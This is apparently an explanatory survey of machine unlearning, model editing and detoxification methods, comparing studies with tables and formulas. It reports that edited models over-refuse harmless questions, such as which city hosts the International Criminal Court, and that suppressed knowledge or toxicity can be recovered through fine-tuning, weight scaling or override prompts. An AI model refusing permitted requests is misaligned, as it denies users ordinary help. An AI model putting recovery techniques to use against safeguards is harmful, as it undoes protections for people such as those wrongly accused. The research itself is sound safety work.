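If a model has lost the fact that Prince William is Prince Charles's son, it should also fail when asked about Charles by his full name, asked who William's father is, or asked for the birthday of Charles's son. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 unlearning methods on rephrased questions and these three kinds of related question. The unlearned models could still recall paraphrased answers, and their middle layers still contained the facts.

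The 2025 version of *Erasing Without Remembering* covers 13 methods and gives detailed results for Llama 2 7B after the model unlearned ten TOFU authors. The figures are the probability of the right answer, adjusted for the answer's length.

| Model | Original wording | Rephrased question |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 14.6% | 12.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 83.4% | 60.2% |
| NPO | 84.4% | 61.5% |
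| Preference training with refusals | 92.2% | 69.3% |
| PERMU | 39.2% | 30.1% |

The usual methods clearly hadn't removed the facts. But the models had barely forgotten even the exact wording, so these figures don't show that they forgot only the wording. Wang and colleagues had adjusted the strength of each method to keep all the models about equally useful, which kept the unlearning weak.

Yang and Yeung tested more cleanly whether forgetting depends on wording. They taught small models invented facts and trained a reference copy in the same way but without the facts to be forgotten. Many of the 820 unlearned models they examined matched the reference on the wordings used in training but did much better than the reference on new paraphrases. Among methods that change the loss, including gradient ascent and NPO, 77% to 87% of the models still showed knowledge of the facts. Models unlearned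 by directly subtracting or resetting weights forgot more evenly across wordings, but their knowledge of facts they should have kept was also damaged.

Even a method that passes such tests may not have removed anything. In the 2025 comparison, the best method for questions that used another name for the subject was a prompt, which can't change the model's weights. It told the model to act as if it had never known about the subject.

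### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger's test uses a set of facts chosen so that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the rest. The developer tries to remove all of them from the model. An evaluator then gets the unlearned model and four-fifths of the facts, and tries to recover the remaining fifth. Any facts the evaluator recovers must have come from the model's weights.

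They tried this on Llama 3 8B with three methods: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. One of the three sets of facts paired twentieth-century events with their years, and the other two came from existing tests of knowledge. They made each method as strong as possible without lowering accuracy on other tasks by more than 5%. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after the evaluator's treatment, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same treatment. It was at least 88% for every method on all three sets.

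Removing the retain term often made no difference, so the need to protect other knowledge can't be the only reason for suppression.

The result was different for the fourth set, which paired random names with random years of birth that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy under the same treatment, so those two methods left little more than guessing and seem to have removed these facts.

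Deeb and Roger checked whether the evaluator could have missed birthdays that were still in the model. They taught a model the birthdays using only the first half of its layers and unlearned them using only the second half, so the information had to still be present. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and the evaluator brought it back to 83%. The evaluator might still miss information if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model.

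This result comes from only one set of fine-tuned facts, but it casts doubt on much of the more encouraging evidence. The facts about TOFU's fictional authors were also taught by fine-tuning, so the depth scores above may be higher than the same methods would achieve on pretrained facts. A false conviction that Maran's developer introduced during fine-tuning might really be removable, but one that the model learned from newspapers in pretraining probably isn't, at least with these three methods.

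### Methods that pass more of the tests

Newer methods do better, but the way some of them work would not suit a developer trying to correct a falsehood. AltPO, with a depth of 0.82, trains the model to give plausible alternative answers instead of refusing. If the alternatives are false, it replaces one hallucination with another. In Maran's case, the developer could use the true answer, "witness". UNDIAL had an even higher depth but did very badly on a separate test of whether an outsider could detect that the model had seen the data.

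Ye and colleagues' ROCR was the best method in their Llama 3 results on all four question formats. It changes one feed-forward matrix, with an update much like AlphaEdit's, so that the hidden state for one name becomes the hidden state for another. After they redirected Stephen King to Donald Trump, the model retrieved facts about Trump when asked about King. The change takes seconds and has little effect on other knowledge. But ROCR doesn't need to erase anything about King, and it makes the model give false answers about him by design. Redirecting Maran to someone else could produce new accusations against her.

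PERMU, from Wang and colleagues, adds noise to the tokens of the subject's name, as causal tracing does, so that the model can't tell whom the question is about. It then trains the model towards the target

p(y | noisy question) − C · p(y | question)

which favours words that fit the grammar and penalises those that depend on knowing the subject. The constant C sets the strength of the penalty. The published version reports improvements of up to 50.40% on the target facts and 40.73% on related ones. In the table above, PERMU halved the probability that the other methods left on rephrased questions, but it was still more than twice that of a model never trained on the authors.

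### Why neither goal guarantees the other

Deeb and Roger accept that removal is more than safety strictly requires, because making information hard enough to reach could be enough. They object, however, that developers tend to overestimate how well suppression works, since nobody can try every possible way of asking for the information.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that removal and suppression are separate goals. They define removal as exact unlearning or something close to it, because a developer cannot delete an entry from a model as they could from a database. Most unlearning of generative models aims at suppression. *Position* (2026) objects that researchers also use "machine unlearning" to mean output suppression, refusal and model editing.

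The tests above show that suppressing information doesn't guarantee its removal. If a law requires a company to remove somebody's data, a model that merely doesn't repeat the data may not comply, though suppression may be enough if the law covers only what the model produces.

Removing data doesn't guarantee suppression either, because models generalise from the data that remains. A model retrained without a certain phone number can still produce it by combining patterns from other numbers. A model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spider-Man may still draw him, perhaps from photographs of people in costume. The developer could delete those photographs too, along with comic books and pictures of spiders, but the model would then lose much more than the ability to draw Spider-Man. Users can also supply missing information in a prompt. If they describe a person whose data the developer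 removed, the model might infer that person's health from similar people in the training data.

An output filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to recognise him, so information about him stays somewhere in the system even if the developer has removed it from the model.

Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that removal can make an output less likely, which may be useful to a developer who wants fewer errors. But TOFU's comparison model still made up answers about authors absent from its training data, and a model retrained without the mistaken story about Maran could just as easily output "defendant".

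Suppression that held up for every form of question would help Maran more than removal that left the model to guess. But suppression would protect her only while the developer controls the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can train the model further, which might bring back the suppressed conviction.

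## Toxicity as a tendency: what each method does about it

The customer-service model's insults have no single subject, and no single reply could replace them. When a customer writes that his parcel is late, a good reply might apologise, ask for the order number or explain the delay. Banning words wouldn't solve the problem either, because whether a word is abusive depends on its context. "Stupid" is an insult in "that was a stupid question" but not in "sorry about that stupid error on our website".

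Researchers also use "detoxify" for two different aims. Some want to reduce abusive language, which is the firm's problem. Others want to stop models from helping with dangerous or illegal requests, though a model can give such help in polite language. A method that achieves one aim may do little for the other.

### Toxic directions and preference training

Toxicity is not tied to a single subject, but it has a detectable pattern inside a model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, to separate toxic comments from harmless ones in GPT-2 Medium, and it classified 94% of comments correctly. The probe also defines a direction in the space of hidden states. The further a hidden state lies along that direction, the more likely the text is to be toxic.

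They then looked for value vectors in the feed-forward blocks that point in nearly the same direction. Some of these vectors make swearwords more probable. Others do the same for contemptuous words that aren't swearwords, and one of them promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting one of the swearword vectors from the last layer's hidden states lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse.

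The standard remedy for toxicity is preference training, often in the form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), from which NPO was derived. Its loss is

L = −log [ r₊^β / (r₊^β + r₋^β) ]

Here r₊ and r₋ are the same kind of ratio as r in NPO, r₊ for the better reply and r₋ for the worse one. β is again a setting. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 1, if the better reply becomes twice as likely and the worse one half as likely, the fraction is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

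DPO lowered GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed the toxic value vectors. Tiny changes throughout the model shifted its hidden states so that they no longer gave those vectors large coefficients. To confirm this, Lee and colleagues multiplied by ten the weights that trigger seven of the toxic vectors. The score rose to 0.458, slightly above the original model's, with no loss of fluency, so DPO had suppressed the toxicity without removing it.

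*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) found that this explanation was incomplete. Copying the coefficients of the 256 most toxic vectors from a DPO-trained model into the original reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect across four models. The rest came from small shifts throughout the feed-forward blocks, which weakened vectors that point in the toxic direction and strengthened vectors that point away from it. A developer therefore can't reproduce the effect of preference training by editing a short list of toxic weights.

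### Unsafe answers from safe documents

The firm might hope that a store of polite, approved documents would improve the model's behaviour. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested a similar idea on eleven models with 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered every question twice, once without documents and once with five Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved by BM25. A classifier, Llama Guard 2, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. "Unsafe" here covers far more than abuse, and also includes instructions for writing malware and tailored financial advice.

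Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe answers much more often with retrieval. Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. The table shows how often six of the models gave unsafe answers, depending on what they had retrieved.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
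| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Unsafe documents did the most harm per question, but only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained one. For Llama 3 8B, the overall rate is therefore

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

and about 82% of its unsafe answers followed entirely safe documents.

An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use. For example, it turned a document about how police track vehicles with GPS into advice on using GPS to evade the police. In other cases, the model added harmful details from its own weights, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training on questions alone doesn't carry over to summarising documents. Even one document could change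 a model's behaviour, and adding more tended to make it worse.

Gemma seems to be an exception, but it also refused 22.2% of a set of harmless questions, while no other model refused more than 4.7%. Its rate of unsafe answers is low partly because it is unable to use the documents.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers may since have included retrieved documents in safety training. The firm's customers are also complaining, not asking for help with crimes. But if its chatbot looks up delivery policies before replying, a patch that works without documents needs to be tested again with them.

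### Goodtriever: retrieving examples of abuse

Retrieval can reduce toxicity if the system uses it to choose words instead of supplying facts. Goodtriever, which Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *Goodtriever*, introduced, has one store of toxic comments and one of harmless comments. For every position in every comment, the store holds the hidden state for the text so far and the token that came next. As the model writes, the program finds the closest hidden states in each store and turns their next tokens into probabilities, with closer matches counting for more. It then combines these with the model's own probabilities:

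p(token) ∝ p_model · (p_harmless / p_toxic)^α

Suppose the model is choosing between "mistaken", with a probability of 0.4, and "stupid", with 0.6. The harmless store gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and the toxic store gives them 0.4 and 0.6. With α = 2, which the follow-up *From One to Many* (2024) reports using, the results are 0.4 × 2² = 1.6 and 0.6 × (1/3)² ≈ 0.067. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives "mistaken" a probability of 0.96 and "stupid" 0.04.

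Pozzobon and colleagues tested this on 10,000 harmless openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The expected maximum toxicity of GPT-2 Large fell from 0.39 to 0.22, and its toxicity probability fell from 0.25 to 0.04. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text and tends to rise as writing becomes less fluent, rose from 24.7 to 27.1. Generation took 77% longer. Expected maximum toxicity fell less for the larger OPT 6.7B, from 0.45 to 0.31.

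Goodtriever's main advantage is that the firm could add new kinds of insult to the store without retraining anything. When Pozzobon and colleagues added abuse aimed at five demographic groups, one group at a time, the results were competitive with those of a method that retrained its helper models on all the examples at each step. However, Goodtriever needs the model's hidden states and token probabilities, which a firm that rents a commercial model usually can't get.

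### DINM: editing one layer

ROME needs a subject to find the place to edit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, compare whole replies instead. Their method, DINM, starts with one harmful request, a safe reply and an unsafe reply. It picks the layer ℓ where the hidden states for the two replies differ most:

ℓ = argmax ‖h_safe − h_unsafe‖

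DINM then trains only the second feed-forward matrix in that layer to make the safe reply more probable. A second term in the loss keeps answers to ordinary questions close to the original model's. DINM also ends every prompt with an instruction to give the correct answer if the request is reasonable.

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called SafeEdit by combining 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 attack prompts, which are texts designed to get round safety training. It tests the edited model on the question alone, with a different attack prompt, with a different question, and with both changed. The first row of the table gives the average share of safe replies across these four tests.

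| Measure | Llama 2 7B Chat, before | After | Mistral 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies | 43.5% | 86.7% | 47.3% | 96.8% |
| Fluency | 6.66 | 5.28 | 5.34 | 4.58 |
| TriviaQA | 55.2% | 53.4% | 51.2% | 47.5% |
| Summarisation | 22.3 | 20.2 | 16.4 | 13.0 |

One example had an impressively broad effect, but part of the improvement came from the added instruction. With the original request counted as a fifth test, Llama averaged about 44% before any change, 65% with only the instruction and 89% with the full method. The edited models also tended to repeat themselves.

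On a separate test set, 92.2% of Llama's replies were safe after DINM and 84.2% after DPO. For Mistral, the figures were 97.1% and 93.7%. DPO cut Mistral's TriviaQA score from 51.2% to 6.1%, while DINM cut it to 42.9%. The large drop under DPO is probably due more to that training run than to preference training in general, since DPO left Mistral's abilities intact in the ProFS experiments described below.

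Wang and colleagues suggest that DINM erases toxicity from the weights, whereas DPO only bypasses it. Measured with their probe, the edited matrix became 2.72% less toxic under DINM and stayed almost unchanged under DPO. The reduction is small, and they present the explanation as a hypothesis. SafeEdit mainly tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so its results aren't direct evidence that DINM would stop insults.

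### ProFS: removing a toxic subspace

*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProFS, a method that targets abusive language itself. ProFS starts with pairs of toxic and harmless sentences and subtracts the harmless sentence's hidden state from the toxic one's. It then removes the part of each difference that lies along the average harmless hidden state, because that average mostly encodes common words such as "the". Singular value decomposition then finds the directions in which the remaining differences are largest. In GPT-2, the top two directions corresponded to swearwords and the next two to topics such as politics, so the researchers removed only the top two. For larger models they removed ten.

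If the chosen directions are v₁ to v_k, each with length 1, the edit is

P = Σ vᵢvᵢᵀ

W_new = (I − P)W

where W is the second feed-forward matrix and I is the identity matrix. For example, suppose the only toxic direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the block's output is (1, 2). The part of the output along that direction has length 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which has no toxic component. ProFS makes this change in every layer from about the middle of the model upwards, and needs no training.

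Uppaal and colleagues gave ProFS 500 pairs of sentences and DPO 2,000. The table shows toxicity scores on the prompts chosen to provoke abuse, and perplexity on Wikipedia text before and after ProFS.

| Model | Toxicity, original | After DPO | After ProFS | Perplexity, original | After ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 48.0% | 36.4% | 26.8% | 29.7 | 32.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5% | 36.4% | 30.4% | 7.5 | 8.0 |
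| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 33.5% | 24.0% | 26.0% | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5% | 45.3% | 43.5% | 14.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-J | 45.3% | 43.7% | 37.4% | 13.2 | 14.5 |

The four larger models' average scores on seven ability tests changed by less than one point. ProFS also worked almost as well when the toxic and harmless labels were swapped in half of the pairs, because reversing a difference doesn't change the line it lies on.

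These results don't show that ProFS is better than preference training with plenty of data. Yang and colleagues used the same prompts and toxicity classifier, but had about 24,600 pairs available for DPO. Toxicity fell from 0.545 to 0.210 in GPT-2 Medium and from 0.507 to 0.191 in Mistral 7B, much larger reductions than in the table. ProFS looks most useful to a firm with only a few hundred logged insults, since even 50 pairs reduced GPT-2's toxicity substantially.

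Toxicity scores need to be checked against fluency. When the researchers skipped the ProFS step that protects common words, GPT-2's toxicity fell to 9.9%, but its perplexity rose to 94.9 and it wrote nonsense. They also warn that subtler faults would be harder to separate from what the model should keep. For example, a condescending remark like "Try reading the manual this time" contains no swearword, so removing the swearword directions might not affect it.

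### From Quark to layer-specific unlearning

*Quark* (2022), an early unlearning method, has a model write many texts, scores them and sorts them into bands from worst to best. It puts a band label in front of each text and trains the model on the labelled texts, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In use, the program always supplies the label for the best band. The model can still write toxic text, but it has learned to do so after the label for a worse band, which the program never supplies.

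Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues proposed a different approach, task arithmetic, in the same year. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text, which changes its weights from θ to θ_toxic. The difference is a task vector, and the developer subtracts it from the original:

θ_new = θ − λ(θ_toxic − θ)

If the toxic training raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.56, then with λ = 1 the new value is 0.44. But the toxic copy also learns useful things from its training, such as how to write fluently, and subtraction removes those too. A later method, Ext-Sub, is meant to subtract only the harmful part. In Wang and colleagues' tests on SafeEdit, it raised the average share of safe replies from 43.5% to 58.9% for Llama and from 47.3% to 53.1% for Mistral, far less than DINM did.

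More recent work suggests that toxicity needs its own unlearning objective. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, first tried an objective like RMU's, which pushes hidden states towards a random direction. They had designed it for dangerous knowledge, and it reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. They then trained a separate toxicity probe at each of several layers and found that most of the resulting directions had little in common, especially in the early layers. Their new forget loss is

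L_forget = Σᵢ (hᵢ · vᵢ)²

where hᵢ is the hidden state at layer i for the last token of a toxic text, and vᵢ is that layer's toxic direction. The loss is zero when the two are at right angles at every chosen layer, so that the hidden states contain nothing along the toxic directions.

Applying this to nine layers reduced toxicity by 6–24% in four models with seven or eight billion weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing only one or two layers had almost no effect. Atil and colleagues also multiplied the non-toxic share of the output by the model's MMLU score, corrected for guessing, so a model with no toxic output and perfect answers would score 1.

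| Model | Original | RMU | Layer-specific method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Only Llama improved much. The comparison may also favour the new method, because the data for its probes and the classifier that scored the results came from the same project, TRuST. Atil and colleagues didn't compare the method with preference training, so it is unclear whether a developer should choose it over DPO.

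Yao and colleagues recommended unlearning partly because bad replies are easy to collect. But Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Preference Alignment and Machine Unlearning*, show that unlearning every bad example isn't always best. They estimate the effect of unlearning one example as

ΔJ ≈ −(ω/2) ∇J · ∇log p

where J measures how well the model's replies match people's preferences, p is the probability of the bad reply and ω is how strongly the developer unlearns it. Unlearning helps if making the reply more likely would lower J, and does harm if it would raise J. Suppose a logged reply correctly explains the refund policy in five sentences and ends by calling the customer an idiot. Unlearning all of it would also make the explanation less likely. Feng and colleagues therefore choose which examples to unlearn and give each one its own weight.

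### Over-correction

A patch against toxicity can also make a model refuse harmless requests. When Wang and colleagues asked which city the International Criminal Court is based in, models edited with DINM or Ext-Sub usually apologised and said they had no opinions or biases. The models had learned to imitate the refusal in the editing example.

Harmless talk about minority groups is especially at risk, because abusive comments often name these groups. A patch can then treat the name as a sign of abuse, as early versions of Perspective API did with "I am a gay man". Goodtriever could make the same mistake. If "gay" appears much more often in its toxic store than in its harmless one, the formula makes the word less likely even in a friendly sentence. Pozzobon and colleagues didn't test for this. Two 2021 studies of earlier methods, by Xu and colleagues and by Welbl and colleagues, found that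 detoxified models became worse at handling text about marginalised groups or in their dialects. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists harm that shifts to other groups as the typical failure of using unlearning to correct bias.

The firm can reduce this risk by including preference pairs in which a customer mentions their religion, sexuality or disability and the better reply is a normal, helpful one. This should make the model less likely to avoid those subjects. Some pairs should also reward quoting abuse accurately in incident reports. ProFS may make accurate quotation harder, because it removes the same directions from the feed-forward output whether the model is insulting someone or quoting an insult.

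## The methods compared on the same tasks

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests of one kind of method at a time, but a few studies have run two kinds on the same task. Their results depend heavily on how many corrections the researchers made, what they wanted the model to answer afterwards and how they scored its answers.

### Half a million changes to Wikidata

*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compares editing with retrieval on a long stream of real facts. Its benchmark, WikiBigEdit, has 506,035 questions in eight batches, based on facts that were added or changed between successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024. Before any editing or retrieval, five models with seven or eight billion parameters got about 82% of the questions wrong.

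After each batch, the researchers asked the original questions, reworded versions, and versions in the voice of a character such as a pirate. They also asked about similar facts that should have stayed the same, and asked two-step questions that combined two of the new facts. For example, if the new facts are that podcasts are named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod, the two-step question asks who makes the product that podcasts are named after.

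The retrieval method stored the question-answer pairs and put the two closest matches in the prompt. The models correctly answered nearly all of the original questions, 78.6% of the reworded ones and 66.2% of those in a character's voice. On Llama 2 7B, ROME, its variant R-ROME, and MEMIT all collapsed within a few hundred edits. WISE lasted longer, but its accuracy fell back to that of the unedited model within 10,000 edits.

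Ordinary fine-tuning also beat the model editing methods. Training small added matrices (LoRA) on each batch worked well for about the first 100,000 facts, but then the model increasingly forgot them. Merging, which blends the matrices from each batch with the earlier ones, started more slowly but kept working through the whole stream. Merging doesn't increase the time a model takes to answer, whereas retrieval up to doubled it.

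This test was easy for retrieval because the store contained the test questions with their right answers, and no document contradicted them. A store that still held the newspaper's story about Ilse Maran would contain such a contradiction. The comparison left out AlphaEdit and later editors designed for long sequences of edits. The results are strong evidence against using ROME, MEMIT or WISE for a constant stream of updates, but not against changing weights in general, since fine-tuning with merging changes them too.

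Even with this ideal store, retrieval barely helped with two-step questions. The search found the first fact for fewer than half of them, and both facts for only 10%. When it found both, the models still struggled to combine them. Accuracy on older reworded questions also fell as the store grew, because the search increasingly returned newer entries instead of the right ones.

### Choosing a fact before answering

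He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, go further and recommend against changing weights for small updates. In their alternative, selective contextual reasoning (SCR), a dense retriever finds candidate facts in a store. The model then picks the fact that fits the question and uses it to answer, or answers from its weights if none fits. This selection step matters because the retriever can return a fact that doesn't answer the question. For example, a question about Leonardo DiCaprio's mother has an embedding close to that of a stored fact about his citizenship.

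They compared SCR with ten editors on three models, using 839 false facts from Wikidata and 1,301 from zsRE. The editors made the changes one after another. An answer counted as correct if the target appeared in its first 30 tokens. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the Wikidata facts:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Facts that follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 7.9% |
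| ROME | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 58.5% | 42.4% | 16.9% | 13.8% |
| WISE | 1.9% | 2.4% | 88.7% | 6.4% |
| GRACE | 95.4% | 0.1% | 98.4% | 8.0% |
| SCR | 92.4% | 83.6% | 98.0% | 35.3% |

SCR had the best balance, but its results depend on how well the model uses the text it is given. On the older Llama 2 7B, SCR's efficacy on the same facts was 52.3%, compared with 91.9% for GRACE, which memorises exact prompts.

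Some of the editors' failures may also come from poor settings. AlphaEdit scored zero on every measure with Llama 2, which He and colleagues attribute to settings that its developers had tuned for Llama 3. ROME's average across the four measures with Llama 2 fell from 44.8% after ten Wikidata edits to zero after 100. The full test is therefore weak evidence about a single correction like Maran's, although just ten ROME edits cut Llama 3.1's specificity to 9.6%.

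The two studies got different results when they tested retrieval on facts that follow from a correction. SCR raised accuracy on them from 7.9% to 35.3%, while retrieval on WikiBigEdit hardly raised it, probably because the questions differ. One SCR question asks for the currency of the country where DiCaprio is a citizen. It names him, so the search can find the stored (false) fact that he is Syrian, and the model can supply the Syrian pound from its weights. The WikiBigEdit questions require two stored facts and leave out the name that links them.

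### Forgetting as an edit

An edit that replaces an answer with "I don't know" is also a form of unlearning, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five editors with four unlearning methods in *Editing as Unlearning*. The models had to forget either 40 real-world facts from pretraining or 20 facts about invented contracts that the researchers had taught them by fine-tuning.

The main measure was the share of the right answer's words that appeared in the model's reply. With F for this share on the facts to forget and R for the share on the facts to keep, the overall score is

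score = 1 − F + R

A perfect score is 2. A model that forgets either everything or nothing scores 1. The table shows the scores this formula gives for their results on both models.

| Method | Llama 2, pretrained facts | Mistral, pretrained facts | Llama 2, fine-tuned facts | Mistral, fine-tuned facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
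| Preference training with refusals | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.68 | 1.06 |
| WISE | 1.48 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.61 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.07 |

Li and colleagues' conclusion that editing is especially strong on pretrained facts holds for Llama 2 but not for Mistral, where gradient ascent with a retain term beat both editors. On fine-tuned facts, an unlearning method came first on both models. The retain term gives unlearning an advantage, though, because the editors had no examples of what to keep.

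AlphaEdit held up best on reworded questions. On Llama 2, rewording raised the share of the right answer in its replies only from 0.08 to 0.14, compared with 0.28 to 0.46 for WISE. But replies with a low share can still be nonsensical. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the model edited with AlphaEdit answered "204 years ago." Twenty people rated WISE's replies the most trustworthy, though only at about 3 out of 5. AlphaEdit's replies became somewhat more trustworthy when the model wrote a refusal tailored to each question before editing.

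ROME and MEMIT severely damaged the model in the main comparison, but both did much better when five questions were joined into each edit, so that forgetting 80 facts took only 16 edits. ROME then scored 1.62 and MEMIT 1.63, about the same as AlphaEdit. The questions could be joined because many questions can share one refusal. This wouldn't help a developer with 80 ordinary corrections, because each one needs its own answer.

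### Why WISE passes one test and fails another

Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, got a much less favourable result with WISE. On Llama 2 7B, they tested WISE, ROME and IKE, which puts worked examples of the edit in the prompt. The task was to forget a tenth of TOFU's invented authors. They tried three replacements for each answer: the word "dummy", a false answer and an evasive one.

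The measure of forgetting compares the edited model with one that was never trained on information about the authors. For each model, it calculates how probable false answers are relative to true ones, then runs a statistical test on the two sets of results. A p-value above 0.05 counts as a pass because the test found no clear difference.

| Method | p-value | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 1 | 0.61 |
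| ROME, "dummy" | 0.121 | 0.15 |
| IKE, false answers | 0.249 | 0.47 |
| WISE, all three targets | below 0.000001 | 0.60–0.61 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | below 0.000001 | 0.59 |
| Preference training with refusals | below 0.000001 | 0.54 |

Only ROME with "dummy" as the replacement answer and IKE with false answers passed, and neither is attractive. ROME ruined the model's other answers, and with longer replacement answers it often produced no output at all. IKE worked by giving the model falsehoods to repeat, such as the claim that a cookbook was the best-known work of an author who writes about leadership.

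The WISE result is mostly due to software. In Hossain and Kagal's version, the edits did not take effect while the model was generating text, so it kept giving the original answers, whereas in *Editing as Unlearning* they did take effect. This may not fully explain the result, because WISE also did poorly in *Editing as Unlearning* at making Llama 2 forget facts learned through fine-tuning, and TOFU's facts about fictional authors are learned the same way.

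The ranking depends just as much on how success is measured. Applying the formula from *Editing as Unlearning* to the word-overlap scores that Hossain and Kagal report reverses it. Preference training with refusals scores 1.72, ROME with "dummy" 1.05 and IKE with false answers 0.87. The statistical test measures how closely a model resembles one that never knew the facts, and it penalises forgetting too much as well as too little. Gradient ascent failed it partly because it made false answers more probable than they were in the comparison model. The word-overlap formula measures only whether the old answer has gone and the others remain. For Maran, who needs the model to stop repeating one accusation, word overlap is more relevant, though it would not detect a new accusation in place of the old one.

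### What happens with more examples

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared AlphaEdit with the unlearning method ReLearn on 13 models with up to 123 billion weights. It used between one and 10,000 training examples on biology, economics, history and physics. Both methods had to install a new fact, so ReLearn had to do more than make the model forget. The facts formed hierarchies, from a broad concept such as the DNA double helix down to a detail such as the year of its discovery.

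Editing tended to change related facts as well as its target, while unlearning tended to remove too little. When the researchers examined open-ended answers, they put unwanted changes to related facts at 35% for editing and 15% for unlearning, and incomplete forgetting at 20% for editing and 35% for unlearning. Editing also produced more contradictions, at 30% compared with 12% for unlearning. The paper is inconsistent about where editing spreads furthest, naming broad concepts in one place and details in another.

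With one or ten examples, AlphaEdit changed the models' output probabilities more than ReLearn did. With 100 examples, ReLearn changed them more, and its effect kept growing up to 10,000 examples while AlphaEdit's levelled off. This suggests that editing is better suited to a few corrections, but a larger change in the probabilities isn't necessarily a better one.

Both methods had low accuracy. With ten examples on Llama 3 8B, editing reached 25% and unlearning 16.7%. The questions had four options, so guessing would also score 25%. Scores below that could mean that the models still tended to give the old answer. Editing reached 50–60% in economics, but many of the comparisons are between updates that had largely failed.

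### Imitating forgetting with a document store

Retrieval can also suppress an answer. *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding entries to the store. An entry about Harry Potter contains a description of the books, so that the search will find it, and an instruction not to generate anything about them. When a user asks about Harry Potter, the program puts both parts in the prompt. The weights don't change, so the method also works on commercial models such as GPT-4o.

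The researchers tested it on 100 Wikipedia topics, with five questions on each, and had GPT-4o judge whether the model had forgotten the topic. The table compares it with gradient ascent and μ-unlearning on Llama 2 7B. μ-unlearning uses two small models to shift the large model's output.

| Measure | Gradient ascent | μ-unlearning | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged forgotten | 35.9% | 43.4% | 99.8% |
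| Judged forgotten, reworded questions | 28.6% | 18.2% | 97.1% |
| MMLU afterwards (about 35% before) | 26.3% | 33.2% | 35.4% |
| Time to forget five topics | 4,752 s | 3,177 s | 63 s |

The comparison favors retrieval. The two training methods had to make the model forget a whole topic from five question-answer pairs, none of which appeared in the test, and the study didn't include stronger methods such as NPO. Retrieval used GPT-4o as its search engine, which found the right entry every time. A more ordinary retrieval system, used with a different model, found it 96.2% of the time.

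Wang and colleagues accept that the model keeps the information, so their method works only if users can't reach the model without going through the store. Prompts designed to override the instruction sometimes succeeded, though the model still withheld the information more than 87% of the time. The researchers also report that the score on a test for memorised text fell from 4.1% to 1.3%, close to the 1% expected by chance. Since the weights didn't change, the added text must have caused the drop.

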